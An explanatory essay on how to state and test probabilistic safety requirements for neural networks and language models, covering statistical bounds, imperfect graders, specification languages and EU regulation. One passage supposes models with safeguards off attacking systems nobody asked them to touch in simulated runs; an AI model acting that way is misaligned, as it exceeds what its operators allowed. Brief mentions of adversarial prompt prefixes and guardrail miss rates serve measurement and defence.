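A tester can limit an image perturbation by capping how much any pixel changes. The text that a user gives to a language model, called a *prompt*, has no comparable measure. Adding the word "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Researchers therefore usually choose a distribution over prompts instead of a perturbation size.

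Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) did this for bias, in a design that *Lumos* (2025) describes. They start with prompts that are identical except for a sensitive attribute, such as a person's gender. They then put the same randomly chosen prefix, meant to provoke bias, in front of each prompt. A separate classifier compares the model's answers and labels them biased or unbiased. Each prefix produces one pass or one failure, and the binomial formula gives a bound on p. For example, 50 prefixes without a failure would give 95% confidence that p is at most about 6%. This bound covers only prefixes drawn from the chosen distribution, so it does not apply to a prefix that a hostile user writes.

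The answers are random too. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each at random, according to probabilities it computes. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to 0.1% of requests. The first does so with probability 0.001 whatever the prompt, while the second always does so for one prompt in a thousand and never for the others. A test with one answer per prompt can't distinguish them. But someone who sends any single prompt to the first model 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. With the second model, repeating a prompt doesn't change whether the answer is harmful, so the user has to find a prompt that triggers a harmful one.

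Testers therefore need to distinguish the average failure probability from the share of prompts with a high failure probability. Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour from the probabilities for individual queries, because the highest of these determines what a persistent user could obtain.

Even for one prompt, nobody can compute the failure probability by listing every answer, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero for well-trained models, because harmful answers are too rare to appear in the sample. Its method guides the model towards harmful answers to find a higher lower bound.

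The probability that a model gives a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If a guided search finds a harmful answer with probability 0.00002, then p, the total probability of a harmful answer, is at least 0.00002. Ordinary sampling would produce that answer only once in 50,000 attempts on average. But a lower bound can only show that a model is unsafe. Showing that a model meets a requirement of the form p ≤ ε takes an upper bound, and a search that finds no harmful answers doesn't provide one.

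The probabilities also depend on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. The same paper gives separate confidence intervals for one prompt at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. A certificate that omits this setting doesn't identify the system the testers examined.

*BEAVER* (2025) proves bounds on a model's behaviour for each prompt, without sampling the model's answers. It then uses 300 random prompts per task to estimate what share of the whole distribution of prompts is risky. In a privacy test, at least 42% of the prompts were risky for each of the five models, with 95% confidence. Those prompts were adversarial, so this figure doesn't describe ordinary use.

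### Graders that make mistakes

When there are thousands of answers, testers often use a second language model to judge whether each one is harmful. That model can miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones, and these two errors have different consequences.

Suppose a grader misses at most a share b of the harmful answers, and q is the share of all answers that it flags. Then q is at least p(1 − b), so

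p ≤ q / (1 − b).

If the grader flags none of 3,000 answers, the rate at which it flags answers, q, is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. The limit on the rate of harmful answers, p, is barely higher than this if the grader misses 2% of them, but doubles to 0.2% if it misses half. With false alarms, the limit on p still holds but can be too high to be useful. If a grader flags 1% of harmless answers, it will flag about 30 of the 3,000 even when none is harmful, and the limit on p will be above 1%. People can correct for false alarms by reading the 30 flagged answers, but to correct for misses they would have to read the other 2,970.

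Testers therefore need a bound on b as well. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) calculates one for language models that decide which inputs to allow. Its method counts how many malicious examples from a set-aside sample the judge wrongly allows, then applies an exact binomial bound. Because the developers try several sets of instructions for the judge, the method divides the permitted chance of a wrong bound among them. With 300 malicious examples and no misses, a single set of instructions would have a miss rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence. If the developers tried 50 sets, the limit for each would be 2.3%.

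This bound holds only for attacks drawn the same way as the examples. A new type of attack could raise the miss rate, and every failure probability measured with that judge would then be too low.

### A rate and its test conditions

The conditions of a test can matter more than the resulting percentage. Suppose testers switch off the safeguards on two language models and run both in the same simulated computer network. One model attacks a system that nobody asked it to touch in 30% of runs, and the other does so in 6%.

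These results would be good evidence that the first model is more likely to do this in that simulation, but they wouldn't show that 30% of its tasks in use would end in an attack, because most users would give it other tasks and the safeguards would normally be on. The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of runs. Fifteen attacks in 50 runs and 150 in 500 both make 30%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 45% in the first case and 26% to 34% in the second.

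Harmless questions can lead to the same problem. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that state how confident they are and pass a question on when that confidence is below a threshold. The researchers used ARC, a collection of school science questions, to set thresholds for five models, aiming to keep errors to at most 20% of the questions each model answered itself. When they applied these thresholds to TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often get wrong, all five models exceeded the limit, with error rates between 21.3% and 50.6%.

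Even when the questions did not change, only three combinations of model and question set received a statistical certificate at the 20% limit, and none did at 10%.

### Four requirements compared

The table lists the two requirements alongside two others: random noise should not change an image classifier's answer, and the taxiing aircraft's system should detect No Entry signs.

| | Noise on one image | Sign detection | Group fairness | Language model's answers |
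|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is random | The change to each pixel | The approach to a sign, including weather and light | The person | The prompt, and usually the answer |
| What counts as failure | The network's answer changes | The system misses the sign after 12 images | The ratio of two rates is too low; no single decision fails | The answer is harmful, biased or wrong |
| Who labels it | Nobody; the original image has a known answer | People or a simulator establish where the sign was | Records show each person's group and, for some definitions, qualifications | Usually another model, sometimes people |
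| Access needed | Running the network is enough for a test | Running the whole system | Running the network for VeriFair; a formula for FairSquare | Seeing the answers for a test; token probabilities for some bounds |
| Limit | 0.0001 in PROVERO's tests | 0.0002 per sign | A ratio of at least 0.8 or 0.85, so no ε | 20% for wrong answers in one study; below one in a billion if billions of requests must all be safe |

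The first row shows why testers can't simply transfer a result from one column to another. A failure probability of 0.0001 over random noise and the same probability over approaches to a sign refer to different events, and a network can do well on one and badly on the other.

The source of randomness also determines which tests count as independent, as with the 12 images from one approach to a sign. Suppose testers collect 100 answers to each of 300 prompts and find no harmful ones. They have 30,000 answers, but only 300 independent prompts. With 95% confidence, they can say that at most 1% of prompts lead to a harmful answer within 100 attempts. They can't use the 0.01% limit that 30,000 independent tests would support.

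### Why the methods stay separate

Test inputs are much easier to get in some of the four cases than in others. Testers choose the noise on an image themselves, so they know its distribution exactly and can generate as much as they want. For hiring, they can fit a population model to census data, with some error. For signs, they need real approaches to a sign or a simulator that matches them. For a language model, they would need to know what people will ask, and users change their prompts when they discover what works.

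These differences largely determine which methods are available. FairSquare needs a formula for the distribution, while VeriFair and PROVERO need only a source of random inputs. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* describes this as PROVERO's only assumption. It is easy to meet for noise on an image, but for signs and prompts, most of the work is obtaining representative inputs.

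Researchers could also justify a dedicated method if exploiting the structure of one problem made it faster. The evidence for such a speed advantage is mixed. Boetius and colleagues' tool handles probabilistic requirements in general, yet it was faster than FairSquare on fairness. They also compared it with ε-ProVe, a sampling tool limited to uniformly distributed inputs. On one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, ε-ProVe took 65 seconds to show with 99.9% confidence that p was at most 3.61%, while the general tool took 10 seconds to prove a limit of 2.92%. The general tool was both faster and tighter in 13 of 36 such comparisons, and ε-ProVe kept some advantage in the other 23.

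Structure helped more clearly in the smallest census problems. With up to three inputs, running the network on every possible combination of input values was faster than using the general tool. This stopped being practical with four inputs, which allow 38,000 combinations. So speed is a good reason to use a special method on some problems, but it doesn't explain why fairness as a whole should have one.

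Different authorities also require different evidence. *Quantifying Program Bias*, by Albarghouthi and colleagues, traces its fairness requirement to a recommendation of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which compares selection rates. Aviation regulators instead limit the probability of a failure per flight hour. A court hearing a discrimination case and an aviation regulator have no use for each other's measures. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, by Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), notes that manufacturers must satisfy the authority responsible for their product, such as the European aviation agency or Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency.

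Existing tools reinforce these divisions because they take different inputs. FairSquare takes a decision program and a population model, while most verifiers take a network and a set of linear inequalities. A team with a tool that works for its regulator probably gains little by rewriting its requirements for another tool.

### What general frameworks can unify

Several researchers have tried to describe these problems in a common way. Huang and colleagues reviewed 202 papers and sorted verification results by the strength of their guarantee. A Boolean guarantee is a definite yes or a counterexample. An approximate guarantee gives a one-sided bound, and an "anytime" guarantee gives upper and lower bounds that keep improving. These three require a mathematical proof, while a statistical guarantee allows a stated margin of error. The same categories could describe results on fairness or language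 models. But the safety properties in the survey, such as local robustness and limits on how fast outputs may change, concern regions of inputs, and none of them compares two groups in a population.

Berrada and colleagues go further and give one formula for both worst-case and probabilistic requirements:

∀D ∈ S: ψ(output distribution of f under D) ≤ 0.

S is again a set of input distributions, and ψ turns the output distribution into a single number, such as the failure probability minus ε. To express local robustness, S can contain distributions that each put all their probability on one input within distance r of the original image. A requirement on every distribution in S is then a requirement on every input within that distance. The formula can also cover group fairness if the network's output includes the person's group, because ψ can then compare the two rates.

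To check the formula, Berrada and colleagues calculate an upper limit on ψ over all the distributions in S. They divide this calculation into a smaller problem for each layer of the network and link the layers with adjustable functions called multipliers. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid limit. Simple multipliers often give a loose limit, which more complicated ones can tighten, though they take more computation.

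The method outperformed earlier, narrower ones in experiments. For a network with random weights that reads handwritten digits, it raised the share of images with proved robustness from 60.2% to 74.6%. This is good evidence that a general approach need not be weaker than a dedicated one. But the researchers still had to derive new mathematical bounds for two types of requirement before a computer could handle them. Users also have to supply S and ψ without help from the formula. For the sign detector, that means describing the weather, light and airports that aircraft will encounter.

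SAVER, a toolbox by Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, is general in a more practical way. It accepts samples from any network, or from a larger system that contains one. The user specifies a set of acceptable outputs, the probability with which outputs must fall in it, and a confidence level. SAVER then measures how far each output lies inside or outside the set. If too many fall outside, it calculates how much larger the set would have to be to meet the requirement.

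In one test, a simulated aircraft steered along a runway using TaxiNet, the neural network that estimates its position from camera images. The aircraft started 5 metres from the centre line, and noise disturbed every image. After 100 metres, it had to be within 1 metre of the line with probability 0.9. SAVER ran 381 simulations in two hours and found that the system did not meet the requirement. One of its two methods enlarged the limit by 0.9 metres, and the other by 1.25 metres.

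The second figure has stronger support than the first. The first method uses the distance at which 90% of the simulated runs succeeded, but it guarantees only that this measured share is within 10 percentage points of the true share, which could therefore be as low as 80%. The second method uses the worst of 126 runs and supports a probability of 0.9 with 99.9% confidence. In both cases, an engineer still has to decide whether the wider limit is safe.

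The test result also depends heavily on the source of the samples. At the same speed, the 30,000 simulations needed for a limit of 0.0001 would take more than six days, and the result would still apply only to aircraft that start 5 metres to one side and receive images with that type of noise.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* claims more broadly that its framework can express the fairness, privacy and robustness properties in recent research. PROVERO, as defined there, compares one probability with one limit. This suits the requirement that changing a person's sex should rarely change the answer, because each person either passes or fails. The 80% rule involves two unknown rates, so a tester would have to bound each separately and combine the results, as VeriFair does.

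These methods already share most of their statistics. The papers on judges, deferral, harmful answers and risky prompts all use the exact binomial interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. But the developers of each method had to create their own source of prompts, definition of a failure and way of detecting one.

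## Could one standard cover probabilistic requirements?

The methods for checking probabilistic requirements already use mostly the same statistical techniques, so a common standard seems possible. It could specify the language for writing requirements, the evidence needed to show that a requirement is met, or the largest failure probability allowed. Researchers have made the most progress on languages, although the one that verifiers share cannot express probabilities.

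### A shared language without probabilities

The annual verification competition states its problems in a language called VNN-LIB. The first version of VNN-LIB never formally defined its syntax, so verifier developers implemented incompatible variants. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give the language a grammar, number types and a semantics that defines the exact mathematical problem each query represents. They also wrote these definitions in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to make sure the definitions are consistent.

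Take the earlier toy network that computes y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) for two inputs between 0 and 1 and fails when y is above 0.8. After a line giving the version, the query is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.8))
```

The first three lines declare a network with two inputs and one output. The network is in a separate file. The word "real" lets the verifier ignore rounding, whereas "float32" would require an answer correct for 32-bit arithmetic.

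The last assertion describes a failure, because the verifier searches for an input that satisfies all the assertions. If no such input exists, the property holds. Here the verifier could return the input (1, 1), which gives an output of 1.

Nobody can write "at most 0.01% of inputs give an output above 0.8" in this language. The declaration fixes how many inputs there are and their type, but not how likely each value is, so the query contains no input distribution D. The assertions also apply to one choice of X at a time. A query with assertions A₁ to Aₙ means

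∃X: A₁(X) and A₂(X) and … and Aₙ(X),

and the answer is "yes" whether the failing inputs fill 2% of the square or a billionth of it.

Version 2.0 allows a limited form of counting, because a query can include several copies of one network. Suppose the input is a whole number from 0 to 9,999 and all values are equally likely. A requirement that at most 0.01% of inputs fail then allows at most one failure. A user can declare two copies of the network and search for two different inputs that both fail. If no such pair exists, the requirement holds. A limit of 1% would need 101 copies. The method doesn't work for continuous inputs, because any failing region with nonzero area contains infinitely many points.

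VNN-LIB could still provide part of a standard for proved bounds. In the earlier example, the verifier showed that p was at most 0.047 by finding seven squares with no failures and adding up the remaining area. Checking each square takes one ordinary VNN-LIB query. A probabilistic standard would only have to add a way to describe D and a format for listing the squares and their probabilities, so that others could check the sum. Roy and colleagues mention proposals to add derivatives and proof certificates to the language, but none to add probabilities.

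### Vehicle and CAISAR

VNN-LIB queries are hard for people to write. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example in which the one-line formula for local robustness takes a couple of thousand lines in the first version of VNN-LIB, for a single image of a digit. They describe two languages, Vehicle and CAISAR, in which users write a short specification that a program translates into queries for verifiers.

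*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates its approach on a simulated car in a cross-wind. The road is 6 units wide, the wind's effect changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. A neural network f takes the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y, and chooses a change in the car's sideways speed. The car must never leave the road, however long it drives.

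Vehicle divides the proof between two programs. The verifier Marabou checks the network's part, which is

∀x, y: |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The network's output must therefore stay within 1.25 of y − 2x. A correction of exactly y − 2x would bring the car back to the centre line if the sensor were perfect and the wind steady. Sensor errors can move the car by up to 0.25 through the previous reading, y, and up to 0.5 through the current reading, x, which the formula doubles. The network's error adds less than 1.25 and the wind up to 1, so the total is less than 3, the distance from the centre line to the edge. Agda checks this argument for every step of the journey.

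The network had more than 20,000 nodes, about a thousand times as many as in earlier proofs of this kind, though Daggitt and colleagues admit that the task needed far fewer.

The proof contains no probabilities. Suppose a real sensor is wrong by more than 0.25 on at most one reading in a million. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of any such error is at most 1%, so the car stays on the road with probability at least 99%. An engineer has to add this calculation by hand, because specifications in Vehicle are written as properties that must hold "for all" values.

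CAISAR builds on WhyML, an existing language for program specifications. It works with more verifiers than Vehicle but lacks Vehicle's link to proofs about the surrounding system. Both languages can load a dataset and check a property around every image. Vehicle's result is a list with one true or false entry per image, and certified accuracy is the share of true entries. Generalising from that share to other images requires an input distribution and a statistical test, and the specification includes neither.

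Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that neural networks would benefit from a probabilistic specification language. Socrates, a platform that Pham, Li and Sun presented in 2020, already accepted probabilistic queries as well as worst-case ones. But its language did not become the common one, and the verifiers in the annual competition use VNN-LIB.

### Probabilities in NASA's requirement tool

FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, translates requirements written in a restricted form of English into logical formulas. In December 2025, Mavridou and colleagues published a version that adds probabilities and translates requirements into PCTL*, a logic for stating how likely a system's future behaviour is to satisfy a condition. In a 2024 talk, they had planned to use PCTL, a simpler logic that allows fewer combinations of conditions over time.

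A short example comes from Mavridou, in *Let’s speak FRETish*. The software "shall with probability >= 0.95 for 1000 seconds satisfy ! error", where "!" means "not". FRET turns this into

`P>=0.95[ G<=1000 (! error) ]`,

where G means "at every step". The limit applies to a whole period of operation, whereas p ≤ ε limits failures on single inputs. If errors were independent and equally likely in every second, the software would need an error probability of no more than about 0.00005 per second.

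Which part of a requirement the probability covers can change which systems pass. One requirement from the aerospace company RTX is that, whenever something enters the runway, the system must detect it at the next time step with probability above 0.99. Suppose something enters the runway on one flight in 1,000. If the probability covered the whole requirement, a detector that never reported anything would pass, because there is nothing to report on 99.9% of flights. FRET therefore applies the probability only to what must happen after the condition is met.

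Another RTX requirement shows why engineers need a formal language. The English version requires detection "with probability greater than 0.99%", while the FRET version requires a probability above 0.9999. The English percentage looks like a mistake, and a test based on it could have passed a detector that misses 99 intrusions out of 100.

FRET could express 334 of the 391 requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected. Most of the others contained time limits that it doesn't support, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units" for a queue to become full. The researchers tested the translation on randomly generated models and found an error that they say people could easily have missed. An engineer at RTX reported that the tool made the logic accessible to people with little training in it, but that conditions and modes of operation still required a deeper understanding.

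A FRET requirement contains a probability but no input distribution. Engineers have to supply a separate model that gives the probability of each change in the system's state. A program called PRISM then checks whether the model satisfies the requirement.

A system can meet a requirement under one probabilistic model and fail the same requirement under another. For example, a detector might miss an intrusion 30% of the time at each step. Under a model in which misses are independent, it reports the intrusion within ten steps with probability above 0.9999. Under a model in which a miss at the first step means a miss at every later step, it fails on 30% of intrusions.

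FRET also can't show that a limit on a network is strict enough for the system that uses it. A user can record the limit for one image as the "child" of a limit for the whole aircraft. But according to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which applies the tool to a robot that helps people dress, this relationship only organises the requirements and has no logical meaning. Someone still has to calculate whether meeting the limit for one image is enough to meet the limit for the aircraft.

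| Language | Can it state a probability? | Source of the input distribution | What checks the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | No | None | Neural network verifiers |
| Vehicle | No | None, though it can load a dataset | Verifiers for the network, Agda for the system |
| CAISAR | No | None, though it can load a dataset | Neural network verifiers |
| FRET with probabilities | Yes | A separate model of the system | PRISM and similar programs |

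### Standards and law outside aviation

International standards bodies also treat proof and sampling separately. The ISO/IEC 24029 series concerns the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a 2021 technical report, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, and the committee has worked on a third part about statistical methods. Even a complete series on robustness would leave out many other requirements, such as a limit on missed road signs or a comparison of hiring rates.

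The European Union's AI Act has a wider scope. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's level of accuracy and how they measured it. Article 9 also requires them to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act therefore calls for a limit like ε to be set before testing, but gives no value for it.

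Levy and Perl point out that neither article specifies what form the evidence must take. They also cite legal scholars who criticise the Act for letting most providers assess their own systems. Two companies selling similar products could choose limits of 0.05 and 0.0001, and each could argue that its limit was appropriate.

European standards could narrow this choice. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the Act, and a provider that follows an officially recognised one will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. But Levy and Perl say current AI standards in general are almost entirely about process. Such a standard might require a provider to choose a threshold, justify it and keep records, but set no limit on how often the system may fail.

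The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, allows more time to settle this. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that already need safety approval.

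Levy and Perl find that the US and Chinese approaches also set no maximum acceptable failure probability. The risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary, and organisations using it define how much risk they will tolerate. China regulates particular services, such as recommendation algorithms and generated media, and classifies their risk mainly by their power to influence public opinion.

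### An authority sets the limit and a tool tests it

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage procedure to fill the gap. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability ε and the range of inputs that the certificate will cover. The developer then uses the statistical tools RoMA and gRoMA, which estimate how often random perturbations make a network fail, to show that the failure probability is within the limit.

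They argue that ε is a value judgment and that engineers shouldn't make it alone. Drivers who obey speed limits still have fatal accidents, and society accepts some of these in exchange for being able to travel. Setting ε would make a similar choice explicit, and the people affected could challenge it. The second stage needs no access to the network's weights, so an independent laboratory could repeat the test. A provider would have to repeat it whenever the system or its conditions of use changed substantially.

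The separation is useful whatever tool does the testing. If a developer chooses ε after seeing the results, almost any network can pass.

The case for the second stage is weaker. Levy and Perl take civil aviation as their model, but aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours applies to a whole function, such as flight control, not to the software alone. Aviation is therefore a precedent for setting a public limit on a whole system, but not for testing software against that limit by sampling.

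One example of the procedure uses a neural network that detects pedestrians for a car's automatic emergency brake. The allowed failure probability is 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, taken directly from aviation. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the American road death rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 270 times the proposed limit. The two figures measure different things, since a braking failure needn't kill anyone, but a regulator would need a reason to hold one part of a car to such a strict limit.

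The authority then divides the limit among different causes of failure:

p ≈ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ ≤ ε.

Here pᵢ is the probability of failure under condition i, and the weight wᵢ is how often that condition occurs. The three conditions are glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Levy and Perl set the weight for noise at 1, because it is always present, but give no values for the other two. The table uses invented figures to show how such a budget could work.

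| Condition | How often it occurs (w) | Failure probability allowed under it | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic noise | 1 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Glare | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Scratched lens | 0.001 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total | | | 10⁻⁹ |

Rare conditions are easier to test because their limits are higher. Checking a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence takes about 12 million tests without a failure. But noise is always present and is allotted only part of the total, so its limit is stricter than the original one and takes 6 billion tests to check. The budget also depends on how common each condition is expected to be. If scratched lenses were ten times as common as expected, they would contribute 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ by themselves, well over the total limit. No row covers glare on a scratched lens, which may be worse than either alone.

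The demonstration stops before any measurement and specifies no network, sample size or failure rate. Levy and Perl write that it validates the method's statistical properties under realistic industrial conditions, but a few lines later they say that full validation would require a real deployed system. The second statement is accurate, because the example shows the order of the steps but provides no evidence that a braking system could pass.

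The procedure would also need two corrections before anyone used it. The limit is per hour, but gRoMA estimates a probability per altered image, and the example doesn't convert one into the other. gRoMA also skips images that the network already gets wrong, so it would never count a pedestrian the network misses in a clear, unaltered image.

Levy and Perl list several limits of their approach. RoMA and gRoMA are academic tools that industry has not adopted. The certificate doesn't cover attackers, unfair treatment or inputs outside the agreed range, and it becomes invalid if conditions change. A badly chosen range could produce a correct certificate that has little to do with real hazards.

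Another problem is that RoMA assumes a network's scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, Levy and Perl suggest changing the range of inputs until they do, and stating which inputs the certificate no longer covers. For a language model, this could mean testing with similar words instead of typing errors, even though users will still make typing errors. The suggestion also undermines the first stage, in which the authority is supposed to fix the range before anyone tests the network.

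### What a standard would have to fix

Repeating a test against the same limit with new random samples can change the verdict, so a repeat doesn't simply confirm or defeat the certificate, as Levy and Perl say it does. In the earlier test that allows no failures in 30,000 inputs, even a network with a tenth of the permitted failure rate fails the test about a quarter of the time. Two laboratories testing that network independently would reach different verdicts in about 38% of cases, even if neither made a mistake. A standard therefore has to specify the sampling plan and what happens when results conflict, as well as ε.

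The requirement below covers the taxiing aircraft's No Entry sign system. The limit of 0.0002 and the distances come from Pai's example, and the other entries are illustrative.

| What the standard must fix | Entry for the sign system | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure event | The system hasn't confirmed the sign by the time the aircraft is 66 metres away | Testers could count a detection that comes too late to stop |
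| Input distribution | Approaches to No Entry signs at the operator's ten airports, by day and night, in the proportions recorded last year; no snow-covered signs | Testers could choose mostly clear days |
| Largest failure probability (ε) | 0.0002 per approach | The developer could choose a limit after seeing the results |
| Chance of wrongly passing (α) | 0.05 | A short test could pass a bad system by luck |
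| Sampling record | No recorded misses in 16,700 separate approaches, with a log of every earlier attempt | The developer could repeat the test until the system passed |
| Labelling error | Testers overlook at most 10% of misses, checked with 29 planted ones | Misses that nobody noticed would lower the measured rate |
| Period of validity | One year, or until the network, the camera or the list of airports changes | An old result could cover a different system |

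Labelling error raises the number of approaches needed from 15,000, which would be enough with perfect labels, to about 16,700. If testers overlook up to 10% of the system's misses, a true failure probability of 0.0002 can be recorded at a rate as low as 0.00018, so the test has to rule out this lower rate.

The 10% figure also needs evidence. The organisers can mix 29 approaches with known misses into the material that testers review. Testers who overlook more than 10% of misses would find all 29 less than 5% of the time. The system passes only if the testers find every planted miss and record no others, so the overall chance of wrongly passing it stays at or below 5%. The planted misses have to be as hard to notice as real ones. If they all show bright, obvious signs, the check doesn't measure how often testers overlook misses of signs in deep shadow.

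This amount of testing is realistic for an airline. A fleet that makes 100 flights a day, each with two No Entry signs, would record 16,700 approaches in about 12 weeks, so it could renew the evidence every year. A requirement with a limit of one in a billion could take the same form, but no fleet could complete the test.

The form would also work for a proved bound. The entry for α would then be zero, and a list of checked regions with their probabilities would replace the sampling record. The input distribution would have to be given as a formula. The form would still need a period of validity, because the inputs could change after the bound is proved.

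### The case against a single standard

A single standard could make results look more comparable than they are. A buyer who saw only ε and α might treat a certificate for random noise on stored images as equivalent to one for real approaches to a sign.

The details of a test can matter just as much within one field. Levy and Perl cite research, which Perl co-wrote, in which small changes to the format of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and complying at rates of 5% to 20%. If a standard specified only one format, a failure rate of 0.1% in that format would give little assurance about the others.

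Developers would also tune their systems to the test. If the 16,700 approaches were public, a developer could train the network on them until it missed none, and passing would then be almost no evidence of how the network performs on new approaches. Secret or freshly collected inputs reduce this problem, but they cost money. When many companies take the same test, some may also pass by luck. If 20 manufacturers each submitted a system with a failure probability exactly at the limit, one would pass on average.

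Other objections come from differences between sectors. The 80% rule for hiring compares two rates, so it has no ε. An employer could satisfy it with two ordinary limits, offering jobs to at least 40% of women and at most 50% of men, since 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. But a network that offered jobs to 30% of each group would fail these limits, although it treats both groups equally. A common standard would therefore need to allow requirements on ratios.

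Legal responsibility is divided too. The AI Act leaves most requirements for motor vehicles and aircraft to separate legislation. Vehicle regulators would therefore have the main responsibility for Levy and Perl's braking system, even though Levy and Perl present their certificate as a way to meet the Act's requirements.

These objections are strong against a single threshold or test, but they don't rule out a common reporting format. Every sector could use the seven entries in the table, and its own regulator could set ε, choose the input distribution and decide which evidence to accept. VNN-LIB similarly standardizes how to write worst-case properties but lets users decide which properties their network needs. A common format for probabilistic requirements would let readers see at once when two certificates with the same ε refer to different events.

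Agreeing on the format would be easier than filling it in. For the sign system, an airline can count how often its aircraft approach each sign. A company that runs a chatbot can record past requests, but it can't know what users will ask next month or how they will react once they learn what the test covers. Its entry for the input distribution could only describe the sample it used, and would be valid only for a short time. A regulator would then have to decide whether that was enough for the intended use, or whether the system also needed limits on what it could do when it failed.
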